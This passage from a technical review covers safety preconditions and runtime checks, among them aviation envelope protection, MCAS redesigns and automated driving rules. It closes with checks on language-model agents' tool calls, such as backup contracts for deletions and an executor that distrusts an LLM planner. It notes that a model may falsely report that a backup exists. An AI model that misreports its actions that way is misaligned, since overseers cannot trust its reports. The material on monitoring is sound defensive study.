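The modellers wrote the rule that makes a pilot with this false belief pull, so the path is not evidence about why the real pilot pulled. The model is more useful for trying out remedies. Suppose the cockpit announced the loss of protection so clearly that every pilot who noticed the autopilot disconnecting also learned that protection was off. No pilot in the model could then believe that the autopilot was off and protection was on, so the guard for pulling would never be true and the stall would be unreachable.

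That result would hold only for pilots who pull for this one reason. The model does not include airspeed, so it cannot represent a pilot who pulls for fear of flying too fast, one explanation the BEA considered. A designer who relied on the model might install the announcement and leave that pilot without help.

### Generating human errors

Modellers can allow mistakes at every step of a procedure instead of guessing why people make them. In *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, Bolton, Molinaro and Houser start with a model of the correct procedure, which specifies when a person should begin, repeat and finish each step. Their program then lets the modelled person start a step at the wrong time, skip it, restart it, delay it, enter a wrong value or misremember one. The analyst sets a maximum number of errors, because the analyst would learn little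 from a model in which the person could do anything at any time.

In effect, this method drops Ahrenbach's principle PR, under which agents do only what they believe to be safe. A person in the model can perform an unsafe action whatever they believe about its safety, or with no belief about it at all, so the search also covers slips and reflexes.

Bolton and colleagues first tested the method on two medical devices with known problems. Two earlier error generators had each found one of the problems but could not find the other. The new method found both while allowing only one error per run. An operator of a radiation therapy machine could select the wrong mode, correct it too quickly for the machine to keep up, and irradiate the patient. A practitioner using a pain medication pump could enter a wrong value and give the patient the wrong prescription.

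They then checked the repairs that the earlier studies had proposed. The radiation machine now tested its power level before allowing treatment, and the pump required the practitioner to review the prescription. With these repairs, no single error could still cause the harm. The check took under three seconds for the radiation machine but almost three hours for the pump, whose model had about 1.2 billion states to visit.

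The third case was an Apache helicopter whose pilot flies between targets on both sides of a border. Before firing, the pilot reads a location over the radio and waits for confirmation that the target there is hostile. The model checker proved that a pilot who follows the procedure never fires on a target on the friendly side. Bolton and colleagues then allowed errors at one step at a time. In 56 runs totaling just over 34 hours, they found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire.

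The 39 errors fall into ten patterns. In 23 of the errors, the pilot does something else instead of asking for clearance. In six, the pilot misremembers the location and gets clearance for the wrong place, which matches the profile of real friendly-fire incidents involving Apaches. The pilot has real clearance, so firing is permitted but unsafe, much as the robot with the inadequate suit was permitted to enter the burning room. The other nine patterns have no counterpart in accident reports. Bolton and colleagues consider them plausible but had no helicopter to test them on.

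The count of 39 also doesn't show how likely each of these errors is, because the method treats them all alike. An engineer with money for only one repair would need estimates of how often pilots make each error, and Bolton and colleagues suggest adding such probabilities in later work.

Allowing more errors lengthens the search only slightly. In the largest of three test tasks, each additional error added about two minutes. Adding parts to the system lengthens the search much more, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts that act at the same time. This growth, called state explosion, is the main reason model checkers work on simplified systems.

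### An automated copilot with a missing check

The error may also be in the automation. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) checked an automated copilot for short passenger flights within cities. They wrote its rules in Soar, a framework for building programs that reason somewhat like people. In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable while two other position sensors still agree. The copilot warns the pilot, who can accept or reject its diagnosis. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the copilot suggests alternatives.

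Bhattacharyya and colleagues first specified what the copilot and the pilot should each do, and proved that if both did it, the team would have certain properties. For example, the active sensor would not change if the pilot disagreed that it was unreliable. They then translated the Soar rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv and used 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the landing to test whether the actual copilot behaved as specified.

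Simulation and checking together revealed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot. The most relevant error here allowed the copilot to recommend switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. The switch was executable whenever the old sensor had failed and the pilot agreed, but it was safe only if the new sensor worked.

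The researchers found this by comparing the copilot's rules with its written requirements, which included the check. nuXmv verified, for example, that the copilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. A copilot that switches to a broken sensor can still satisfy this property, because it restricts only when the copilot may switch.

An error in the translation was harder to notice. Soar does not require programmers to declare variable types, so the translator has to infer them. One wrong type made nuXmv prove every property it should have rejected. The researchers found the mistake during checking, but a team that tested only properties it expected to be true would have seen nothing unusual. Including a few properties known to be false is an easy precaution.

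The pilot in the model always answers a sensor warning at the next step, so the proof that the team responds to warnings depends on assuming that the pilot does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left for future work the cases where the pilot answers late or not at all.

### Tarom 381 and crude models of flight

An aircraft's speed and altitude change continuously, which makes them hard for a model checker to handle. Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, wrote that the available methods could seldom handle more than five continuous variables. Simulators can reproduce flight accurately, but they cover only one run at a time and may miss a dangerous one.

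Their example is a feature of older Airbus autopilots. During a descent at a fixed angle, the aircraft could exceed its maximum speed, which is lower with the wing flaps extended. The autopilot then switched to a mode that prioritized speed and headed for the crew's target altitude. On an approach, crews usually set this altitude above the aircraft in case they have to break off the landing. The aircraft would therefore begin a strong climb when the pilots expected it to keep descending.

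This happened on Tarom flight 381 from Bucharest to Paris on 24 September 1994. The pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic throttle on, which kept the thrust high. They then apparently set the trim fully nose-up by accident and held the nose down against it. When they relaxed their hold, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled. After this and similar incidents, Airbus changed the design so that the autopilot keeps its descent mode and adjusts the angle to limit the speed.

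With the old design, extending the flaps during a descent had a safety precondition that a pilot could easily miss, which was that either the speed was below the new limit or the target altitude was below the aircraft. Rushby's method for finding such traps, set out in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), is to model both the machine and the operator's idea of it, and use a model checker to look for runs on which the two diverge. For Tarom 381, the pilot's idea of the machine can be as simple as "we are descending".

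Bass and colleagues replaced the equations of flight with rough relations, such as "if the nose is up, the altitude increases". These relations allow more behaviour than a real aircraft has, so the search should include every real surprise of the kind the model can express, along with some impossible ones. *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions* (Rushby, 2016) shows both. In the first counterexample, the speed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step and later fell to zero while the aircraft climbed. Rushby then limited changes in speed to 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to pitch.

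The second counterexample was realistic. With the target altitude set above the aircraft, the pilots began a descent at a speed of about 200 and extended the flaps, which lowered the speed limit from 400 to 180. The autopilot then changed mode and the aircraft climbed. Some of the numbers were still implausible, so Rushby and colleagues reproduced the scenario in a more accurate simulator.

Rushby distinguishes added relations that make the model more accurate from those that only steer the search towards a believable example. A relation that only steers the search may exclude runs that can really occur, so finding nothing under it does not prove the design safe. This search also covered only runs of at most 20 steps, and ruling out longer unsafe runs would have required an additional proof by induction.

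Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, use Tarom 381 to explain why model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. In the follow-up, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), both methods found the known surprise, and simulation found further surprises in the same autopilot logic. Model checking can narrow down which of a huge number of runs to examine, and simulation can test whether the danger is real and what else happens in nearby runs.

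### A few seconds over Überlingen

Some actions change from safe to unsafe within seconds. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Just afterward, the warning system TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. Their descent was executable, but it was unsafe because the Boeing was descending too.

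Rungta, Brat and colleagues, in *Aviation Safety*, modelled the crews, the controllers and their equipment, including how long each activity takes. The aircraft collided in two of ten simulated runs. In both collisions, the Tupolev's crew disconnected the autopilot at the moment TCAS gave its instructions. In two other runs, the Tupolev began to descend four or five seconds after the instructions, and the aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 feet. A model that represented only whether the controller spoke before or after TCAS could not distinguish the collisions from these near misses.

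The simulations also did not reproduce the order of events in the real accident. The controller had finished handing over a late third aircraft before TCAS gave its first warning, but in every simulated run the handover finished after the warning. A systematic search did find runs with the real order, only some of which ended in a collision.

Each run in that search took about 15 minutes to generate, and covering all of them would probably have taken weeks, so Rungta and colleagues tried only the shortest, middle and longest duration of each activity. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of activities. Seven activities give 2,187 combinations, which would take almost 23 days at 15 minutes per run. The search would also miss a collision that happens only at a duration between those tested.

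About a third of the runs ended in a collision. This fraction is not an estimate of how likely the accident was, because the researchers set up the model to recreate it and did not weight the durations by how often they occur.

### Comparing ACAS X with a proved safe region

A proof about continuous motion covers every moment, including those between the steps of a search. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used such proofs to check ACAS X, the FAA's planned successor to TCAS. ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend. They derived a region of states in which each advisory is safe and compared the system's advisories with it.

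*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their safety theorem. With L for the region in which an advisory is safe, it has the form

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] no collision

The aircraft never collide if the starting advisory is safe and, in every round, ACAS X either keeps the old advisory or issues one that satisfies L. Here *init* contains simple facts about the starting advisory and the constants, and *acc* sets the aircraft's acceleration.

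One version of L requires the aircraft's computed positions to be far enough apart at every future time. This is easy to understand but awkward to evaluate, because there are infinitely many future times. An explicit version uses conditions on the present state instead. A program can then take a state, look up the advisory ACAS X would issue there, and calculate whether L holds. If L does not hold, the program has found an advisory that is executable but possibly unsafe, without searching for a path to that state.

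Such a mismatch still needs examination. L requires that the pilot can follow the advisory safely without a later one, so an advisory outside L may do no harm if ACAS X can correct it in time. Aircraft may also hardly ever reach the state where the mismatch occurs. Agreement at the tested states does not guarantee agreement between them, and an advisory inside L is safe only under the proof's assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

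The method also takes a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. The paper's automated method treats each aircraft as a flat cylinder, which looks like a rectangle from the side, and calculates the explicit region from the rectangle's path. This makes it more practical to derive a new region when the designers change an advisory.

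Assumptions about the other aircraft's behaviour are harder to justify. At Überlingen, an advisory to descend would have been safe for the Boeing if the Tupolev had climbed or stayed level. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) therefore models the encounter as a game, as Kabra and colleagues do with a controller and its environment. The other pilot decides independently and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion, so fewer advisories count as safe.

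## Safety checks in automated and shared control

Designers can search a model to find and remove some unsafe actions before a system enters service, but others have to stay possible because pilots need to move the stick and drivers need to use the accelerator. Designers therefore also build checks that test the safety precondition during operation.

### The parts of a check

To turn pre_s(a) into a working check, an engineer has to specify five things:

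- the condition to test,
- the data for the test,
- the moment of testing,
- the response if the condition fails,
- the behaviour if the data are missing or unreliable.

When a pilot pulls back on the airliner's stick, the condition to check is that stall protection is on, according to the flight computers' record of their own mode. The check has to run from the moment the stick leaves neutral until the pilot lets go, because protection can fail while the stick is back. If the condition fails, the system might warn the pilot or limit how far the nose can rise. Conditions can be derived or taken from existing documents. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2026) starts from aviation safety documents to find conditions for drones and other autonomous aircraft.

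Engineers can easily overlook how a safety check behaves when its data are bad. The data may show that the safety precondition pre_s(a) holds, that it fails, or neither, and in the last case the check needs a default. Blocking the action is a suitable default for a factory press, which is harmless while it stands still, but not for a pilot's inputs to the control stick. The redesigned MCAS can switch itself off only because the 737 MAX can fly safely without it.

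The possible responses differ in what they need in order to work.

| Response | Mechanism | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The action does not start | Interlock on a machine guard | A safe state in which to wait |
| Delay | The action waits for a set time or condition | Patient-controlled pain pump | A danger that passes with time |
| Switch to a fallback | A simpler controller takes over | Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 | Enough time for the fallback to work |
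| Modify | A safe command replaces the unsafe one | Stall protection on Airbus aircraft | Accurate sensors and an accurate model |
| Warn | An alarm sounds and the action continues | Spoken "pull up" warning | A person able to respond |
| Hand over | The automation asks a person to take control | Automated lane keeping in cars | A person ready to drive in time |

### Interlocks and lockouts

An interlock prevents a machine from acting until a condition holds. For example, a switch on a machine guard keeps the motor's circuit open unless the guard is closed. Engineers usually wire the switch so that losing its signal, as when a cable breaks, stops the machine just as opening the guard does.

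A safety check that shares its hardware and software with the controller can fail along with it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its designers had left out the independent protective circuits used in an earlier model, the Therac-20, and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors, but with those circuits in place the error only blew fuses.

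Some hospital infusion pumps compare the programmed dose with soft and hard limits stored for the drug. The pump requires the nurse to confirm a dose beyond a soft limit and rejects a dose beyond a hard limit. The hospital can therefore decide for each drug which doses no emergency could justify. Neither limit detects a dose that is normal for most patients but dangerous for a particular patient, because the pump has no data on the patient's condition.

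After each dose, a patient-controlled pain pump disables the patient's button for a set interval, often several minutes, so that the drug has time to act. The pump checks only the time and the total dose, although the danger is that the patient will stop breathing properly. The design relies partly on heavily sedated patients not pressing the button. If a relative presses it for a sleeping patient, the pump can deliver a dangerous dose while working as designed.

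### Switching to a fallback in time

When a vehicle is already moving towards harm, refusing a command does not help, and something else has to take control. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a primary controller, which may be a person or a complicated program, and a simpler backup controller takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by such a system over Arizona in May 2016.

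A student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. While the student was unconscious, spoken warnings sounded in the cockpit and the instructor called over the radio three times. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of the dive, the aircraft would have fallen another 900 feet for each second of delay.

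The monitor must therefore act while the fallback can still succeed, which is earlier than the last moment before harm. How much earlier depends on the fallback. If the only fallback is a wings-level pull-up, the aircraft must begin it while a pull-up can still clear the ridge ahead, even if a turn would still work later.

The earlier car example shows how to calculate the latest moment. At 20 m/s, with brakes that respond instantly, the car needed a gap of 47 m to accelerate safely for half a second. Suppose the fallback's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the car keeps accelerating until they do. It then accelerates for 0.8 seconds in total, covers 16.6 m and reaches 21.6 m/s. Stopping takes another 38.9 m, so the gap must be at least 55.5 m. If the distance sensor can overstate the gap by 2 m, the measured gap must be at least 57.5 m before the monitor allows the car to accelerate.

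A formula for an aircraft's whole safe set may be too hard to find. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the state the aircraft is about to reach and check whether the simulated path avoids harm. This requires a fast computer and a good model, but the monitor only has to simulate one known manoeuvre.

Designers also have to choose when to give control back. If the car's monitor returned control as soon as acceleration became safe again, the car might alternate between braking and accelerating every half second. Requiring a larger gap to return control than to take it prevents this.

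Runtime assurance is attractive mainly because the proof of safety does not depend on how the primary controller works. Developers can replace a conventional controller with a neural network, or update the controller every week, without proving the monitor and fallback safe again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### Changing the command as little as possible

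Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command entirely. In a US Air Force Materiel Command article, Hobbs contrasts this with newer methods that look for the safe command closest to the primary controller's desired command. If u_des is the desired command, these methods choose the safe command u that minimizes |u − u_des|.

Suppose the car is at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m and its controller issues a command to accelerate. A switching monitor would brake at the full 6 m/s². The car could still stop in time if it braked at as little as 1.9 m/s² for the next half second. But the gap at the next decision would then be 30.2 m, exactly the distance the car needs to stop, so it would have to brake fully from then on. A slight error in the measured speed would cause a collision.

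Control barrier functions avoid this by limiting how fast the margin can shrink. For the car, the margin is the spare distance h = d − v²/2B, where d is the gap, v the speed and B the full braking rate. It shrinks at the rate v(1 + a/B), where a is the acceleration, and the filter keeps this rate below αh for some chosen number α. The car may then use any acceleration up to

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

With a gap of 40 m, h is 6.7 m. If α is 1 per second, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, which is gentler than an emergency stop but leaves some margin. The drawback is earlier intervention, since the car may now accelerate at 2 m/s² only with a gap of at least 60 m.

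Safety filters reduce performance more when the model or the measurements are uncertain. Cosner develops filters that keep their guarantees when model and measurement errors stay within known bounds, and finds that they often make robots very conservative. Machine learning can narrow the bounds and restore performance, but may sacrifice the formal guarantee. As a compromise, Cosner also studies methods that limit the probability of harm when disturbances have no fixed bound.

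### Envelope protection with and without override

Flight-envelope protection modifies a human pilot's commands in a similar way. In Normal Law, an Airbus pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the highest angle of attack the computers allow and cannot exceed it. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

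A firm limit lets a pilot who suddenly has to climb over a mountain pull the stick all the way back at once, without feeling for the point at which the wing would stall. An override would be useful only if the limit were wrong, for instance because of a faulty sensor. In October 2008, a unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent the flight computers false spikes in the angle of attack. The computers twice pushed the nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people, and the aircraft did not at first respond when the captain pulled back.

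Alves and colleagues note that envelope protection has caused some incidents and has prevented crews from recovering in others. Gelman and colleagues used Tarom flight 381 to study a different problem, in which the old Airbus speed protection changed the flight path when the pilots did not expect it. An override would have been of limited use to a crew that did not understand what the automation was doing.

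The case for a firm limit therefore depends on how often pilots would exceed it by mistake, compared with how often the limit itself would be wrong. Where both happen, a heavier control is a reasonable compromise because it makes an accidental pull unlikely but still allows a deliberate one.

### Ahrenbach's monitor

A warning leaves the action to the pilot, so its value depends on what the pilot notices. Ahrenbach proposed using DASL to find out what the pilot has missed. The monitor would work in four steps:

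1. It compares the pilot's input with the current instrument readings and finds that pre_s(a) is false.
2. It assumes that the pilot believes pre_s(a), and infers that the pilot is unaware of the readings that make it false.
3. It dims or removes information that is not critical to safety, so that these readings stand out.
4. It restores the other displays once the pilot corrects the input, which Ahrenbach takes as a sign that the pilot is now aware of the problem.

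The fourth step does not follow from the logic. The repaired axiom PR, does(a) ⇒ B pre_s(a), lets us infer a belief from an action, but nothing from the absence of an action. A pilot who releases the stick because the turbulence has eased may still believe that stall protection is on, and may pull again a minute later. A better test would be to ask the pilot to acknowledge the specific reading.

The monitor also acts only after the unsafe input has begun, and it depends on the aircraft's own sensors. If their readings are false, the monitor may highlight the wrong information. Dimming other information has some psychological support, since Alves and colleagues note that a pilot's attention narrows under a high workload. But it could hide the first sign of a second fault, and a computer cannot always predict which information will become critical.

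Ahrenbach wrote that a prototype was being built but reported no test of it. The earlier thesis, *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, likewise describes its proposed remedy as not fully explored. A simulator study could compare crews who see the dimmed display with crews who get only a plain message such as "protection off". Without that comparison, the simpler message is the better choice, as it was for Air France 447.

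### When human and automation disagree

If both a person and a computer can control an aircraft, the designers have to decide in advance whose command prevails. Alves and colleagues write that if this is unclear, the person and the computer may both try to take control, each may behave as if the other has it, or one may act unexpectedly.

They also argue that no automation can both protect the aircraft from a malicious pilot, or from an incapacitated pilot whose inputs look malicious, and let the pilot override it when it fails. If the computer has the same data in both cases, it has to treat the pilot's input the same way, so it can meet only one of these requirements.

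A system that the pilot can override can still rescue an unconscious pilot who makes no inputs, because nobody is using the override. It cannot rescue a pilot who pushes the rudder pedal to the floor during a seizure unless it can recognize the seizure. Even then, whoever or whatever judges that the pilot is incapacitated has the final authority.

MCAS gives a concrete case. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, argue that the original gave fixed priority to the automation and the redesign gives it to the pilot, and that both rules are wrong. They propose a third version, SA-MCAS, which works as follows:

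1. Software estimates the angle of attack in two ways from other flight data, without using the angle sensor itself. One method uses the aircraft's motion through the air, and the other uses its lift, Mach number and altitude.
2. It keeps the estimate only if the two methods roughly agree.
3. It accepts the left sensor's reading if this is close to the estimate, and otherwise tries the right sensor.
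4. If neither reading passes, SA-MCAS does nothing. If one passes and indicates a stall or the risk of one, SA-MCAS pushes the nose down, as often as necessary.

Curran and colleagues built all three versions from public information and tested them in a flight simulator with scripted pilots. In some tests, the researchers made one of the two angle sensors give false readings. In others, the pilot raised the nose so steeply that the aircraft stalled. They then searched for the point at which the aircraft could no longer recover.

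| Test | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck at a false angle | Fails from 17° | No failure | No failure |
| Sensor reads too high by a fixed amount | Fails from 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| Time the pilot has to react to an 18° sensor error | 2.8 s | No failure | No failure |
| Nose-up angle beyond which the stall is fatal, with a 5 s reaction | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
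| Time the pilot has to react to a stall at 50° | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

The original's 2.8-second limit is shorter than the three seconds FAA guidance gives a pilot to respond to a major failure. The redesign allows 3.9 seconds in a steep stall, which is also tight because FAA handbooks treat four-second reaction times as common. SA-MCAS does as well as the better of the two Boeing versions in every test.

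However, SA-MCAS checks only the sensor data, not the pilot's actions, and lets the automation act if the data show a stall. In effect, Curran and colleagues kept the original priority rule and gave the automation better information about whether its safety precondition holds.

SA-MCAS does better in the stall tests because it can act more than once, as the original MCAS did, but this removes one of the redesigned MCAS's limits on harm. If the estimates and a sensor were wrong in the same way, SA-MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Curran and colleagues expect the two estimates to prevent this even if both angle sensors fail, but their stress tests put errors in only one sensor, and the estimates rely on other sensors that may also fail.

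In the stall tests, the redesign did worse only at extreme nose-up angles, above 46°. Pilot training treats any nose-up angle above 25° as an upset. The FAA does not rely on MCAS to recover a stalled aircraft.

The results also depend on how the simulated pilot is scripted. In the simulation, the pilot undoes each MCAS command by turning a hand crank. Undoing one command takes 45 turns, and the next command comes 11 seconds later, so the pilot has to turn the crank more than four times a second to keep up. The simulated pilot could not recover after the third activation. These limits do not apply directly to real crews, who also have electric trim switches. The captain of the Lion Air flight countered MCAS 21 times before handing over to the copilot.

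These results are stronger evidence for giving MCAS better data than for restoring its authority. If an aircraft can fly safely without an automated function, the pilot should be able to overrule that function. The case for letting automation override the pilot is stronger when the danger develops faster than a person can respond and the sensors are reliable, as in the dive over Arizona.

### Activation conditions for automated driving

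The designers of an automated driving system can avoid some conflicts by refusing to let it start in the wrong conditions. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver need not watch the road but must be ready to take over. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system may start only if the driver deliberately switches it on and all of these conditions hold:

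- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's safe operation.
- The recorder that stores who was driving is working.
- The weather, road and other surroundings allow the system to operate.
- The system has passed its self-check.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

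The driver can always press the button that activates the system, but it has no effect unless these conditions hold. The regulation thus makes much of the safety precondition a precondition of activation. It also specifies some of the data the car must use. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds.

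If a condition stops holding while the system is driving, the car normally asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a manoeuvre to minimize risk, such as stopping in its lane. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in that time. The system must therefore either detect the end of a suitable road well in advance or be able to handle the road beyond it. Handing over to a driver, who may be reading, has the same timing problem as switching to a backup controller.

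Tesla intended Autopilot for motorways without crossing traffic and required the driver to keep watching the road, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In March 2019, a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, activated it on a highway with crossings. About ten seconds later, the car drove under a truck crossing the road, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had relied too much on the automation, and listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions as a contributing factor.

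Activating Autopilot on that highway was executable but unsafe. The instruction manual contained the relevant condition, but the car did not check it. An attentive driver could have made up for the missing check. Systems under Regulation 157 cannot rely on the driver's attention, because the regulation allows the driver to look away. If a system does depend on constant attention, its safety precondition includes the driver's state, and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road.

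### False alarms, blocked escapes and reliance

Safety checks can themselves cause harm. Alves and colleagues estimate how reliable a monitor would have to be on an airliner with one pilot and an automated copilot. They want a separate function that watches the whole aircraft, including the automation and the pilot. As a rough guess, they require it to miss no more than one danger in ten. They also allow one false alarm per aircraft per year, which they translate into a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 10,000. They call this combination demanding, because a monitor that reacts to weaker signs of danger catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

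Even this standard may not be enough to keep a crew's trust. Suppose each aircraft meets a real danger once in 100 years of flying, and the monitor detects nine in ten of these dangers. Over those 100 years it gives, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A crew that has learned this may hesitate when a real alarm sounds. A second sign of danger that the crew can check on another instrument would help more than a louder alarm.

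When a safety check blocks actions, a false alarm can take away someone's only escape. A driver trapped between the closed barriers of a railway crossing should drive through the barrier, but an automatic braking system that treats the barrier as an obstacle would hold the car on the track. UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking. The override must be easy to find in an emergency, but a driver who uses it by habit loses the protection.

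People also come to rely on a check, like a pilot who takes stall protection for granted. Their belief that an action is safe is then least reliable just after the check stops working, so the system needs to alert them clearly when that happens.

Developers can also rely too much on a check. Suppose a controller gives one unsafe command in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one in ten of them, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. If the developers take less care with the controller because the monitor is there, and the controller gives unsafe commands ten times as often, the aircraft is as dangerous as it was without the monitor.

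## Checking the actions of agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls. The model writes a command, such as one to delete a file or move a robot's arm, and ordinary software carries it out. That software usually checks that the command is well formed and that the agent's account has permission to issue it. A command can pass both checks and still do harm, because its safety depends on the state of the disk or the room when it runs. The model's description of that state is unreliable, since a model can write that a backup exists when nobody has made one.

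### A contract for a tool call

A contract for a tool lists what must be true before and after a call. *ToolGate* (2026) writes it as {P} t {Q}. Tool t may run only if P holds, and the software accepts the result only if Q holds. In *ToolGate*, the contract is sound if these conditions guarantee that the updated state is well typed and consistent.

Consistency is not enough for a deletion, because a server with no databases on it is perfectly consistent. Suppose that an agent has to delete a database d, and that the harm to avoid is the permanent loss of data. The contract then needs a safety precondition too:

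pre(delete(d)): d exists, and the agent's account can delete it.

pre_s(delete(d)): pre(delete(d)) holds, d is locked against changes, and there is a backup b that

- includes the last change to d,
- has passed a test restore,
- will survive the deletion of d.

post(delete(d)): d no longer exists, and b does.

Suppose the last backup ran at 2:00 and a customer placed an order at 9:30. A rule that required only "a backup" would let the agent delete the database at 10:00 and lose the order. Under this contract, the agent has to lock the database, make a new backup and restore it on a test server before it can delete anything. Without the lock, an order that arrived during the test would be lost. The postcondition can't prevent such losses, because the software checks it only after the data are gone. Permission isn't enough either, because a policy written in a language such as AOPL might let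 the agent delete any database marked obsolete, and that mark doesn't show that a backup exists.

The contract must also define what counts as evidence. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives each capability of a device four sets of rules, covering when an agent may use it, its intended effects, the evidence for those effects and recovery from a failure. Under its contract for a heater, the target temperature counts as reached only after three consecutive readings from a sensor separate from the heater. A reply of "done" from the device counts only as a record that the call took place. By the same standard, a test restore would show that b is usable, but a backup program's success message would not.

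How firmly a condition binds the agent depends on how the developer imposes it, and *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels. The developer can state the condition in the model's instructions and never verify it, have the program test it, or withhold the capability. For the database, the developer would add a sentence to the prompt, have the program test pre_s before each deletion, or give the agent no deletion tool. Only the test both lets the agent delete databases that are safely backed up and stops it from deleting the others.

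### Whether an action will take effect as written

The checks that need the least computation examine the form of an action. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such checks on shell commands and on edits to source files. Althoubi specified the correct result of each action before running any of them, so each trial could be classified as a success, a clean failure that the agent can see and recover from, or a silent failure, in which the action has the wrong effect but raises no error. Althoubi could therefore score safety, the share of admitted actions that do not fail silently, separately from applicability, the share of all actions that the check admits and that succeed. A check that refuses every action gets a perfect safety score but an applicability score of zero.

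The command test used 1,986 valid commands from a collection of examples written by people, and 7,944 invalid ones made by inserting a nonexistent program or option, or broken syntax. The checker uses the shell to test whether the command parses, looks for the program on the machine and compares the options with the program's help text.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
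|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program, syntax and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Program, syntax and all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The ambiguous options have one dash and several letters, which may be one option or several run together. Abstaining on them causes no missed errors in this test because none of the invalid commands contains a nonexistent option of that form. The check would not catch such an option if an agent invented one.

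Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, far more than you would expect from a competent agent. If one command in 100 were invalid, only 12% of the commands that the last version in the table flagged would be invalid. Althoubi's proposed gate therefore blocks a command only if the program is missing or the syntax is bad, and only warns about a doubtful option.

The results for edits are more directly relevant to safety. Suppose an agent tries to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file after someone has added a line above them. The edit is executable, but it overwrites the wrong text. Its safety precondition is that those lines still contain the text the agent meant to replace. Althoubi ran 23,040 trials with 640 edits to 224 Python files. When lines had shifted in this way, edits by line number silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the text to replace never failed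 silently if the match had to be exact and unique.

Looser matching tolerates more changes to the file but can pick the wrong place. It did so in 2.3% of trials with a single change and 39% of trials with several. Althoubi's tool rejects any match that is ambiguous or too short to trust. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for loose matching.

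All of these errors were artificial. Althoubi also tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, but every one was valid, so this test could not measure how many real errors the checks would catch. The checks also don't test whether the intended effect is harmful, so a correctly spelled command to delete a database with no backup would pass all of them.

### Irreversible actions and an untrusted planner

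Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, check the facts on which an action's safety depends. Their simulated rover maintains a base near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare module on record turns out to be useless. A neighbouring unit has working modules, but it is switched on, and pulling one out would permanently damage its connector. The rover needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes and is impossible once Earth has set. Pulling a module out of a unit that is switched off does no damage, so the same arm movement can be reversible or irreversible depending on whether the unit is on.

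A language model plans the repair, and a separate program, the executor, decides which of the proposed actions may run. The executor marks every relevant fact as true, false or undecided. Only measurements can change these marks, so neither the inventory nor anything the model writes can turn an undecided fact into a true one. Two rules then apply:

- A reversible action may run unless one of its preconditions is known to be false.
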